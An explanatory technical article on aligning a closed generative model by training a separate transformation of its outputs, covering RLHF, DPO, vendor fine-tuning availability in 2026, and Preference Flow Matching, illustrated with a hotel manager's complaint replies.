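# Aligning a closed generative model by learning a separate transformation of its outputs

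## What does it mean to align a generator without changing its weights?

A generative model, or generator, is a computer program that produces text, images or other outputs in response to a prompt. Aligning a generator means bringing its outputs closer to what people want. The usual way is to train it further on human judgements, which changes the program itself. But the companies behind the most powerful generators mostly run them on their own machines, and a customer who can only send prompts and read outputs can't train them. That customer can still, for instance, train a separate model that turns each of the generator's outputs into a better one.

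### Generators, weights and preference pairs

Because the same prompt can yield different outputs, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats a generator as a probability distribution over every possible output $y$ given a prompt $x$. The unchanged generator's distribution is called the reference distribution, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A typical language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and appends it to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole output.

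The weights are the numbers inside the program that determine these probabilities, and training sets them. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Someone who has access to the weights can compute how likely any output is and adjust them to make it more likely. A user can query a closed generator, or black-box model, for outputs but cannot read or change its weights.

Suppose the manager of a small hotel uses a closed language model to draft replies to complaints. A guest writes that the shower ran cold for two days. Most drafts explain the boiler at length, but about one in five opens with an apology, and the manager prefers those. When the manager compares two drafts for the same complaint and marks the better one, this produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred output $y^+$ and the other output $y^-$. The mark doesn't show how much better $y^+$ is or why,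 and both drafts may be poor.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe such data as produced by a distribution of prompts, two sources of outputs (often the same generator twice) and a judge. They treat the judge's preference between two outputs as a probability rather than a fixed verdict, which allows for disagreement between people.

### How fine-tuning uses the pairs

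Fine-tuning is further training that changes the generator's weights. The best-known way to fine-tune a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a labeller would prefer. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to produce outputs that score well.

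To get from choices to numbers, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of an output, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference in reward. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1. Training the reward model means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

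The Bradley-Terry model makes a substantive assumption about people. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that the judge prefers A to C about 77.8% of the time. A real judge's rate may be different.

The generator then trains towards this objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give:

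$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the distribution of the generator in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, over prompts on the outside and over the generator's outputs on the inside. The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

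$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and it is 0 for identical distributions. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original distribution. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the generator could drift to outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

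The best possible $\pi$ multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. In the hotel example, suppose that 20% of the original drafts are apologetic, and that an apologetic draft has reward 1 and any other draft has reward 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best distribution has 40% apologies and is 0.11 nats from the original. Halving $\beta$ raises the share to 65% and the distance to 0.47 nats.

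Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best $\pi$ around, so that it expresses the reward through the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Put into Bradley-Terry, this leaves a loss that the generator can minimise on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

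The average is over the preference pairs, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each training step makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$, and gives the most weight to pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers still use the idea. For example, *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) post-trains a new kind of language model with a variant of it. The hotel manager can't use the formula because it requires the probability of both drafts under the generator, which a closed service may not disclose, and then a change to $\theta$.

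The result is commonly measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. Zhang and Ranganath define it as the judge's probability of preferring the system's output, averaged over prompts and both systems' outputs. They prove that win rate and versions of it that rescale the judge's probability are the only scores that respect both the judge's preferences and how often each output occurs.

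A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71 ± 4%. The better prompt closed part of the gap without changing GPT-3's weights.

### What an outsider can reach

How many methods an outsider can use depends on what access the generator's owner gives. Full weights are the strongest form of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, in a discussion of AI auditing, that anyone with the weights can compute the token probabilities, which are more useful than finished outputs alone. Some methods need a different kind of access, the ability to intervene in sampling before the output is finished.

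| What the user can reach | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | Rewriting the prompt, choosing among outputs with a separate scorer, transforming an output |
| Token probabilities | Combining the generator's predictions with those of a smaller model |
| The internal sampling process | Steering the network's internal activations at each step |
| Full weights | RLHF, DPO and other fine-tuning |

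Researchers call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system.

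A method described as "black-box" may therefore still need more than a model's finished outputs. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *BBox-Adapter* that most existing ways of adapting language models without access to their weights still needed token probabilities. One of these, proxy-tuning, fine-tunes a small open model, measures how the tuning shifted that model's token scores, and adds the same shift to the large model's scores. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) describes a watermark detector that uses what the paper calls a black-box interface, but the detector reads the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and commercial services often return at most 20.

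Many closed models do not return token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared the three big closed families and found that only OpenAI's GPT models still returned them, in versions up to GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini offered them in version 2.5 Pro but had withdrawn them by 3.1 Pro. Claude never offered them, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the setting that requests them as one its interface ignores. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) withheld them. A method that relies on token probabilities can therefore stop working when a vendor updates its product, which is a good practical reason to use methods that need only finished outputs.

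### Three places to act

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods that leave the generator's weights unchanged by whether they act before, during or after generation. Methods that act during generation often require access to the model's internals, so users of a closed generator can usually work only on the prompt or the finished outputs. They can align finished outputs by choosing among them or by transforming them.

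The hotel manager would probably start with the prompt, asking the generator to apologise first and stay under 80 words, and including three replies that the hotel liked. Pan and colleagues describe a similar method, URIAL, which consists of little more than three examples and one fixed instruction. The generator's distribution for any given prompt stays the same, and the user gets different outputs by changing the prompt.

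The manager could also request eight drafts and send the best. This method, called best-of-N, draws $N$ outputs from the generator and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer may be a reward model or a person. If one draft in five apologises, the probability that at least one of eight independent drafts does is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. If only one in a thousand apologises, that probability falls below 1%.

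Best-of-$N$ selects its reply from $N$ samples drawn from the generator, which limits how far it can move the distribution. A reply must be among those samples to be selected, so its probability rises at most $N$-fold, and the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cannot exceed $\ln N$. For $N = 8$, this limit is about 2.1 nats.

The third option is to take a single draft and change it. An external transformation is a separately trained map $f$ that receives the prompt and the generator's output and returns a new output:

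$$y' = f(x, y), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

In the hotel example, $f$ would take the complaint and the lecture about the boiler, and return a short reply that apologises and still mentions that the plumber comes on Thursday. The generator supplies $y$ and is not changed. The replies the guest receives still follow a new distribution, in which the probability of each reply is the total probability of all the drafts that $f$ turns into it. A win rate can be measured for this combined system just as for a fine-tuned model. The $\ln N$ limit does not apply, because $f$ can return text that the generator would almost never write, including replies that are worse than the draft.

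The transformation $f$ is trained on preference pairs, with the worse output as the starting point and the better one as the target. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024), state the goal for whole distributions. If $y^-$ is drawn from $p_0$, the distribution of less-preferred outputs, then $f(y^-)$ should follow $p_1$, the distribution of more-preferred outputs. Their method, Preference Flow Matching, moves each sample along a learned continuous path. For text, a corrector, which is a language model trained to rewrite another model's answers, can make the change in one pass. Pan and colleagues include one corrector, Aligner, in their survey of "training-free" methods, although only the generator goes without training and Aligner is itself a trained model.

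Pairs of drafts are awkward training data for this task. When both drafts come straight from the generator, neither is an edited version of the other, and they may differ in ways unrelated to the manager's taste. Suppose the boiler draft promises a plumber and the apologetic one offers a refund. A map trained on many such pairs may learn to offer refunds. In daily use, there is also no label marking the incoming draft as the worse of two. One in five drafts already opens with an apology, and $f$ has to detect those and leave them mostly unchanged.

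## Why not simply fine-tune the closed model?

Customers can't change a closed generator's weights themselves, but several of the companies that run such models will change them for a fee. The customer uploads training examples, the company trains a changed copy of the model, and the customer sends prompts to that copy without seeing its weights. If the company accepts preference pairs, the hotel manager can use DPO without computing any probabilities. As of late 2026, however, companies mostly offer this tuning for their older or lighter models.

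### What customers can still tune

OpenAI's service largely follows the mathematics of DPO. According to OpenAI's guide *Direct preference optimization*, the customer supplies preference pairs and may set $\beta$ anywhere between 0 and 2. OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail.

OpenAI is closing this service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. The only models they can tune on preference pairs are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. OpenAI will shut down both models and all their tuned versions on 14 January, so a customer who trains one on the last permitted day will have about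 eight days to use it.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and has a separate schedule for fine-tuning them. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, customers can train GPT-4.1 there until the base model retires, and can run their tuned copies for another year. In July 2025 Microsoft offered preference tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. These models are now old, and OpenAI recommends that their users move to a GPT-6 model.

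Google has been extending its service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers instead of pairs, became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four belong to the lighter Flash and Flash-Lite lines. The entries for the four Gemini 4 models released in October and November describe file formats and caching in detail but do not mention tuning.

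It is less clear which current Gemini models accept preference pairs. A post on Google's developer forum, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, announced support for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, so that model probably accepts pairs too, but the release notes from late May to late November 2026 don't announce this. Customers could also use preference pairs indirectly. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a preview service for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite in which the customer supplies the function that scores each output. A customer could train a reward model on preference pairs and use it as that function, which would amount to RLHF on a closed model.

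Anthropic's Claude models are the hardest to fine-tune. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. At the end of July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could fine-tune it only in the Oregon region. The model reached its end of life on Bedrock on 10 September 2026, according to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Unless AWS has since added a newer one, Bedrock's customers can no longer fine-tune any Claude model, though they can still fine-tune several of Amazon's own Nova models.

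Customers have also lost some smaller controls. Since July 2026, Google Cloud has ignored custom values of temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. It also rejects requests in which the customer has written the beginning of the model's reply. An external transformation needs neither control.

### When the base model retires

A tuned copy of a closed model is usually available only until the provider retires the base model, or for a fixed period afterward. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later schedule, the post by davevoutila, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

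| Tuned model | Where the customer trained it | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | OpenAI | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Azure | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions | Azure | A year after the base model retires |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud | With the base model, 19 May 2027 or later |

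Providers can shut down a model on short notice. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although it says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

A customer may also find that the successor can't be tuned yet. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a question on Google's forum, a customer described running a production service on tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026. The customer could not then tune any Gemini 3 model. Four weeks before the shutdown date, Google opened tuning in preview for one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model than 2.5 Pro.

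A customer who trains an external transformation and runs it independently can keep it indefinitely. It still needs a generator to supply the drafts, and when the provider retires or changes that generator, the customer has to check that the transformation still improves the new drafts. With either method, the customer keeps the preference pairs and can use them to help train a replacement, but the pairs record the old generator's faults, and the new generator's may differ.

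### Other reasons to keep the change outside

The remaining arguments for an external transformation follow from its position after the generator rather than from experiments, so they don't establish whether the benefits are large in practice.

Because the transformation receives only a prompt and an output, a customer can attach the same one to several generators. Suppose a chain of 40 hotels uses three closed models, and each hotel has its own house style. Fine-tuning every model for every hotel would take 120 tuned copies. With external transformations, the chain would need 40, one for each hotel, and replacing a generator would not in itself require new training. With fine-tuning, replacing a generator would require 40 new tuning jobs. Google allows each project at least one tuning job at a time by default, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, so a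 customer on the minimum allowance would have to run them one after another.

This count holds only if a transformation trained on one generator's drafts works on another's, which it may not. If the first generator's replies lecture guests about boilers and the second's are too brief, a transformation that has learned to cut lectures will do little to improve the second's replies and may shorten them further. This is a source mismatch, meaning that the outputs a transformation receives in use differ from those it was trained to transform. The chain could reduce the mismatch by including drafts from all three generators in the training pairs.

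Matching each user's preferences also requires data from each user. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for tuning. A hotel that receives five complaints a week and marks one pair for each would need 20 weeks to collect 100. An external transformation also needs this data, and it might need more pairs because it has to learn how to rewrite as well as what the hotel likes. The chain could instead train a single transformation on every hotel's pairs, with the hotel's name as an extra input, so that hotels with similar tastes share data. It could also do this with a fine-tuned model.

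Fine-tuning services have also become better suited to many small customers. Google's reinforcement tuning trains adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and runs them on the infrastructure that already serves the base model. The number of users is therefore a weaker reason to use external transformations than the number of generators and how often they change.

Another advantage is that a user can switch the transformation off. Skipping $f$ returns the generator's original output. A customer with a tuned model can send the prompt to the base model instead, as long as the provider still runs it, but that produces a new sample, which may differ from the tuned model's answer for reasons other than the tuning. With an external transformation, the customer has both the original answer and the rewrite of it. The hotel manager can read both, send the original if the rewrite omits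 the plumber's appointment, and keep the two versions as another preference pair. The manager could also apply the transformation to replies to complaints but not to booking confirmations.

The customer takes on more responsibility in return. OpenAI's 13 safety tests apply to models tuned on its platform, but a customer who rewrites the outputs elsewhere has to test the rewrites.

### Prompting may be enough

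A customer may not need to train anything. OpenAI was recommending fine-tuning to businesses in 2025, but began closing the service a year later. Tessl, a software company, argued at the time that the strongest models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. If a model follows instructions, the hotel manager can tell it to apologise first.

OpenAI's withdrawal is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI may have had other reasons. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant mentioned the prospect that models from GPT-5.5 onwards would follow instructions well, while another suspected a shortage of computing power. A developer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money. Google was opening its newer Flash models to tuning in the same months, which it probably would not have done if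 its customers had stopped asking for it.

A better argument comes from OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, which tells customers to set up a reliable test before they train anything, then start with 50 good examples. If those make no difference, the customer should rethink the task or the prompt before adding data. The same order makes sense for an external transformation. The manager can write a careful prompt, measure its win rate against the current one, and only then decide whether the remaining faults justify training a model.

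Prompting has the most trouble with preferences that people can't put into words. Google Cloud presents preference tuning as a way to learn subjective preferences that are hard to define through labels or example answers. The manager may reliably choose one of two apologies without being able to say what is wrong with the other. A few marked pairs can go into the prompt as examples, and a small model can be trained to write the prompt. The worked examples that Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 did not make it perform as well as InstructGPT, but GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, so we can't conclude that prompting would fall short now.

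### Tuning an open-weight model instead

The customer could also replace the closed generator with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can train such a model and keep running it after the developer stops supporting it. Renting that power has become easier. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights, from families including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The customer writes the training loop, including the loss and any rewards. Tinker provides four basic operations that generate tokens, compute gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights), update the weights and save the result. A customer can therefore train with the DPO loss, or with a loss that no closed provider offers.

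Training can considerably improve a small open model on a narrow task. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose accuracy at using software tools rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 70.6% with a method in which expert demonstrations guide the model's learning from its own responses. The company also reports that some business customers have trained models that beat the leading general-purpose models at the customers' own tasks. Those customers had a specific task and matching data, so their results don't show that an open model can replace a closed one on all tasks.

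For text, fine-tuning the closed model is fairly similar to learning an external transformation, because the corrector is itself a language model that the customer has to train, most likely by fine-tuning an open-weight model through a fine-tuning service. The customer could also train that same open model to answer the prompt directly and stop paying for the closed generator.

The closed generator is worth using only if it contributes something that the open model lacks. A modest open model can probably write a good apology for a cold shower without help. If the prompt asks for an analysis of a 90-page lease, a stronger closed model's draft may contain reasoning that the open model could not produce but can preserve while changing the tone. Even if a corrector improves on the closed generator's drafts, it may still do worse than the same open model trained to answer alone. The fair test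 is to train the open model both ways on the same pairs and compare the win rates.

### May a customer train on the outputs?

Preference pairs made from a closed generator's drafts consist of its outputs, and the provider's terms may restrict which models a customer can train on them. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's Commercial Terms as forbidding customers to access its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic uses the same wording in its terms for schools. The clause also forbids customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the services.

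On an ordinary reading, a hotel's private model for rewriting replies to complaints does not compete with Claude. A general-purpose corrector sold to other businesses comes much closer to competing, especially if it learned to write by imitating Claude's better answers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give some reason for caution even in the hotel's case. They state that using Anthropic's own fine-tuning services does not violate "the prohibition on training in the Agreement", provided that the customer trains solely for use of those services. This exemption may be just careful drafting, but it would be unnecessary if the prohibition plainly did not cover private customisation. The exemption does not extend to a transformation that the customer trains elsewhere.

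In its guide, OpenAI recommends collecting good answers from a large model and fine-tuning a smaller one on them. Both models are OpenAI's and the training happens on its platform, so the recommendation doesn't settle whether customers may use the same answers to train their own corrector. Customers of OpenAI and Google need to check those companies' terms separately.

A customer who wants to avoid the question can generate both members of each pair with an open-weight model whose licence permits it, or have staff write them. The transformation then learns from drafts that the closed generator did not produce, which increases the source mismatch.

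## How does Preference Flow Matching turn a worse sample into a better one?

Preference Flow Matching (PFM) trains a separate network to change a less-preferred output in small steps until it resembles the more-preferred ones. At each step, the network takes the current version of the output and returns the direction and speed of the next change.

PFM requires outputs that can change by small amounts, so it treats each output as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, or a single point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Text does not come in this form, so PFM needs an autoencoder to turn it into such a list and back.

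### Moving points from a source to a target

Flow matching is a general method for moving samples from one distribution, the source, to another, the target. It does so with a velocity field, a function $v(t, y)$ that gives a direction and a speed for every point $y$ at every time $t$ between 0 and 1. A chart of tidal currents does the same for the water in a harbour. A point that starts at $y_0$ then moves according to a differential equation:

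$$\frac{dy_t}{dt} = v(t, y_t)$$

In words, the point always moves with the velocity that the field has at its current position. A computer can solve the equation approximately by taking short straight steps of length $h$:

$$y_{t+h} = y_t + h\, v(t, y_t)$$

With $h = 0.25$, the point moves from time 0 to time 1 in four steps. Shorter steps follow a curved path more closely, but each step requires a pass through the network. If the field is right, points drawn from the source at time 0 will follow the target distribution at time 1.

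*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) divides the method into four stages: choose the source and target, choose the intermediate distributions that lead from one to the other, train a network to produce the velocity, and solve the equation to obtain samples.

The source in flow matching is usually Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, and the target might be a collection of photographs. But the source doesn't have to be Gaussian. In *Improving and Generalizing Flow-Based Generative Models with Minibatch Optimal Transport*, Tong, Fatras and colleagues (2023) give a version that works with any source that can supply samples, even if nobody can compute how probable each sample is. Users of a closed generator can get samples from it but can't compute those probabilities. In *Flow Straight and Fast*, Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) turned pictures of human faces into cat faces. In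 PFM, the source is the loser distribution $p_0$ and the target is the winner distribution $p_1$.

### Training on preference pairs

The dataset contains where each path should begin and end, but no velocities. PFM fills the gap by drawing a straight line from each loser to the winner in the same pair and using it as an example of correct motion. In *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, one training step goes as follows:

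1. Draw a prompt $x$ with its winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Draw a time $t$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point $t y^+ + (1-t) y^-$, which lies a fraction $t$ of the way from loser to winner, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Call the result $y$.
4. Give $t$, $y$ and $x$ to the network, compare its answer with the difference $y^+ - y^-$, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error.

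The loss is the average of that squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\; t\sim U[0,1],\;\; y\sim\mathcal{N}(t y^+ + (1-t)y^-,\;\sigma^2 I)}\;\big\| v_\theta(t, y \mid x) - (y^+ - y^-) \big\|^2$$

Here $U[0,1]$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian distribution of noisy points around the line. The symbol $\theta$, which stood for the generator's weights in the DPO loss, now stands for the new network's weights. The generator's probabilities don't appear in this loss.

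Suppose an output is two numbers, the loser is $(0, 0)$, the winner is $(2, 1)$, and the random time is $t = 0.25$. The point a quarter of the way along the line from the loser to the winner is $(0.5, 0.25)$. The target velocity is $(2, 1) - (0, 0) = (2, 1)$ at every time, because a point moving at that velocity gets from the loser to the winner in one unit of time. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise might shift the training point to $(0.58, 0.19)$, but the target would still be $(2, 1)$.

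If this were the only pair, the best field would be $(2, 1)$ everywhere. A new draft at $(0.3, 0)$ would move by the same amount as the loser and end at $(2.3, 1)$, so the difference between the two would stay the same.

The noise gives the network examples around each line as well as on it, but it has a small drawback. Tong and colleagues prove that, when the losers and winners are matched at random, the resulting field connects slightly blurred versions of the source and target, and that the blur disappears as $\sigma$ approaches 0. Liu and colleagues leave out the noise.

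Training takes little compute because the network only has to fit velocities at sampled points, and the differential equation is solved only after training. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) call this property "simulation-free" in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*.

The judge's preference affects the loss only by determining which output is the start of the line and which is the end. PFM therefore needs neither a reward model nor the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it also has no direct measure of how strong a preference is. The length of $y^+ - y^-$ is the distance between the two outputs, so two nearly identical images contribute only a short vector even if the judge strongly prefers one of them.

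### Running the flow on a new output

To use the trained network, the customer takes three steps:

1. Send the prompt $x$ to the closed generator and receive an output $y$.
2. Set $y_0 = y$ and solve the differential equation from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, using $v_\theta$ for the velocity.
3. Return the endpoint $y_1$.

The generator runs once, in the first step. The solver may call the small network many times, but the generator's provider doesn't charge the customer for those calls. Straighter paths need fewer calls. On perfectly straight paths, a single step gives the exact answer, and Liu and colleagues report good images from their first trained flow with as few as two steps.

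The starting point in use is an ordinary draft instead of a known loser, which creates a source mismatch.

Liu and colleagues point out that their loss is symmetric between source and target, so solving the equation backwards, from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$, carries the target back to the source. Reversing a PFM network in this way would make outputs worse. Because the exact flow is reversible, it can't send two different drafts to the same endpoint, although it can bring them very close together.

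### When two winners share a loser

The example now gets a second pair, with the same loser $(0,0)$ and the winner $(2,-1)$. Say the first coordinate measures how warmly a hotel's reply apologises, and the second measures its tone, from formal (negative) to chatty (positive). The manager once preferred a chatty apology to the draft, and another time preferred a formal apology to the same draft.

At $t = 0$, both lines are at $(0,0)$. Leaving the noise aside, the network receives the same input with two different targets, $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. If it answers $(a, b)$ and both pairs are equally common, the average squared error is:

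$$\tfrac12\big[(a-2)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[(a-2)^2 + (b+1)^2\big] = (a-2)^2 + b^2 + 1$$

The error is smallest at $(2, 0)$, the average of the two targets, so the network learns to make the apology warmer and, at this first moment, leave the tone unchanged. Even a perfect network would have an error of 1, so a PFM loss well above zero doesn't necessarily mean training has failed.

The same happens wherever lines meet. Liu and colleagues show that the best velocity at any point and time is the average direction of all the lines that pass through it:

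$$v^*(t, y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y^+ - y^- \;\big|\; y_t = y,\; x\,\big]$$

Training fits the network to one line at a time, not to this average. Tong and colleagues prove that this is enough. The loss on individual lines differs from the loss on the averaged field only by a constant, so the two losses have the same gradient with respect to the network's weights.

A simpler design would train a network to predict the winner from the loser in one step. With a squared-error loss, it would learn to map the loser at $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, the point halfway between the two winners. This averaging is a serious problem for images. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs pictures from the internal features of vision models, notes that a network trained this way returns roughly the mean of the possible images, which is blurry wherever they differ.

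A flow averages directions at one moment and can still change course later. A hand calculation, which is not in the PFM paper but follows from its loss, gives the best field for the two pairs at a point $(a, b)$:

$$v(t, (a,b)) = \big(2,\; \tanh(b t / \sigma^2)\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and is 0 at 0. At $t = 0$ the velocity is $(2,0)$ everywhere. Later, a point with positive $b$ is more likely to be on the way to the chatty winner, so the velocity turns toward it. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a draft that starts at $(0, 0.05)$ ends at about $(2, 0.97)$, close to the chatty winner. A draft that starts at $(0, -0.05)$ ends close to the formal winner, and only a draft with a tone of exactly 0 ends midway between the two.

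A slight lean in the draft's tone therefore decides which kind of apology comes out. A real network only approximates this field, and if it smooths out the sharp turn, more drafts will end up between the winners. That might be acceptable in the tone example, but a point midway between two sharp images is more likely to be a poor blend of both.

### Does it matter which winner goes with which loser?

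Lines from different losers can also cross midway. Suppose two drafts don't apologize, a chatty one at $(0,1)$ and a formal one at $(0,-1)$. In the data, the chatty draft lost to a formal apology at $(2,-1)$, and the formal draft lost to a chatty apology at $(2,1)$. The two lines meet at $(1,0)$ when $t = 0.5$. Their velocities there are $(2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$, which again average to $(2,0)$.

Liu and colleagues explain that the paths of a well-behaved flow can't cross, because the field has only one velocity at each point and time. The chatty draft moves towards the middle, turns back and ends at $(2,1)$, which was the other draft's winner. Liu and colleagues call this rewiring. The flow still produces the right collection of winners, but it doesn't preserve which draft was paired with which winner.

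Rewiring also provably never increases the average squared distance between start and end. In this example, the distance falls from 8 to 4. This is often useful for editing, because the chatty draft gains an apology and keeps its tone. However, the distance is measured between the numbers that represent the outputs, and a small change in those numbers can be a large change in meaning.

Rewiring does harm when the pairs contain information the customer wants to keep. Suppose hotel staff write each winner by editing the loser, and always keep the day of the plumber's visit. A flow that swaps the destinations could turn a draft promising Thursday into a reply promising Friday. *Augmented Bridge Matching* (De Bortoli, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by giving the network the original starting point as an extra input throughout. In the crossing example, the network could then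 distinguish the two drafts at $(1,0)$ and send each to its own winner. The extra input would not separate the two winners that share the loser $(0,0)$.

PFM's network receives the time, the current point and the prompt, but not the starting point. With pairs of unedited drafts there is less to preserve, because many of the differences between a loser and its winner are accidental. Accidental differences that point in varied directions partly cancel in the average, as the tone did at $(0,0)$, while a consistent difference, such as an offer of a refund that appears mostly in winners, remains.

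The choice of pairs also affects how much computation the flow takes to run, since crossing lines produce curved paths that need more steps. Tong and colleagues re-match the samples in each training batch to make the total squared distance as small as possible, a technique known as optimal transport. In the crossing example, it would match $(0,1)$ with $(2,1)$. They found that the resulting flows were more stable to train and faster to run. Liu and colleagues prove that any matching of source and target samples leads to the same final distribution as long as the differential equation has a unique solution, so re-matching doesn't change the target. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* mentions optimal transport as one way to match samples, but its algorithm keeps the judge's original pairs.

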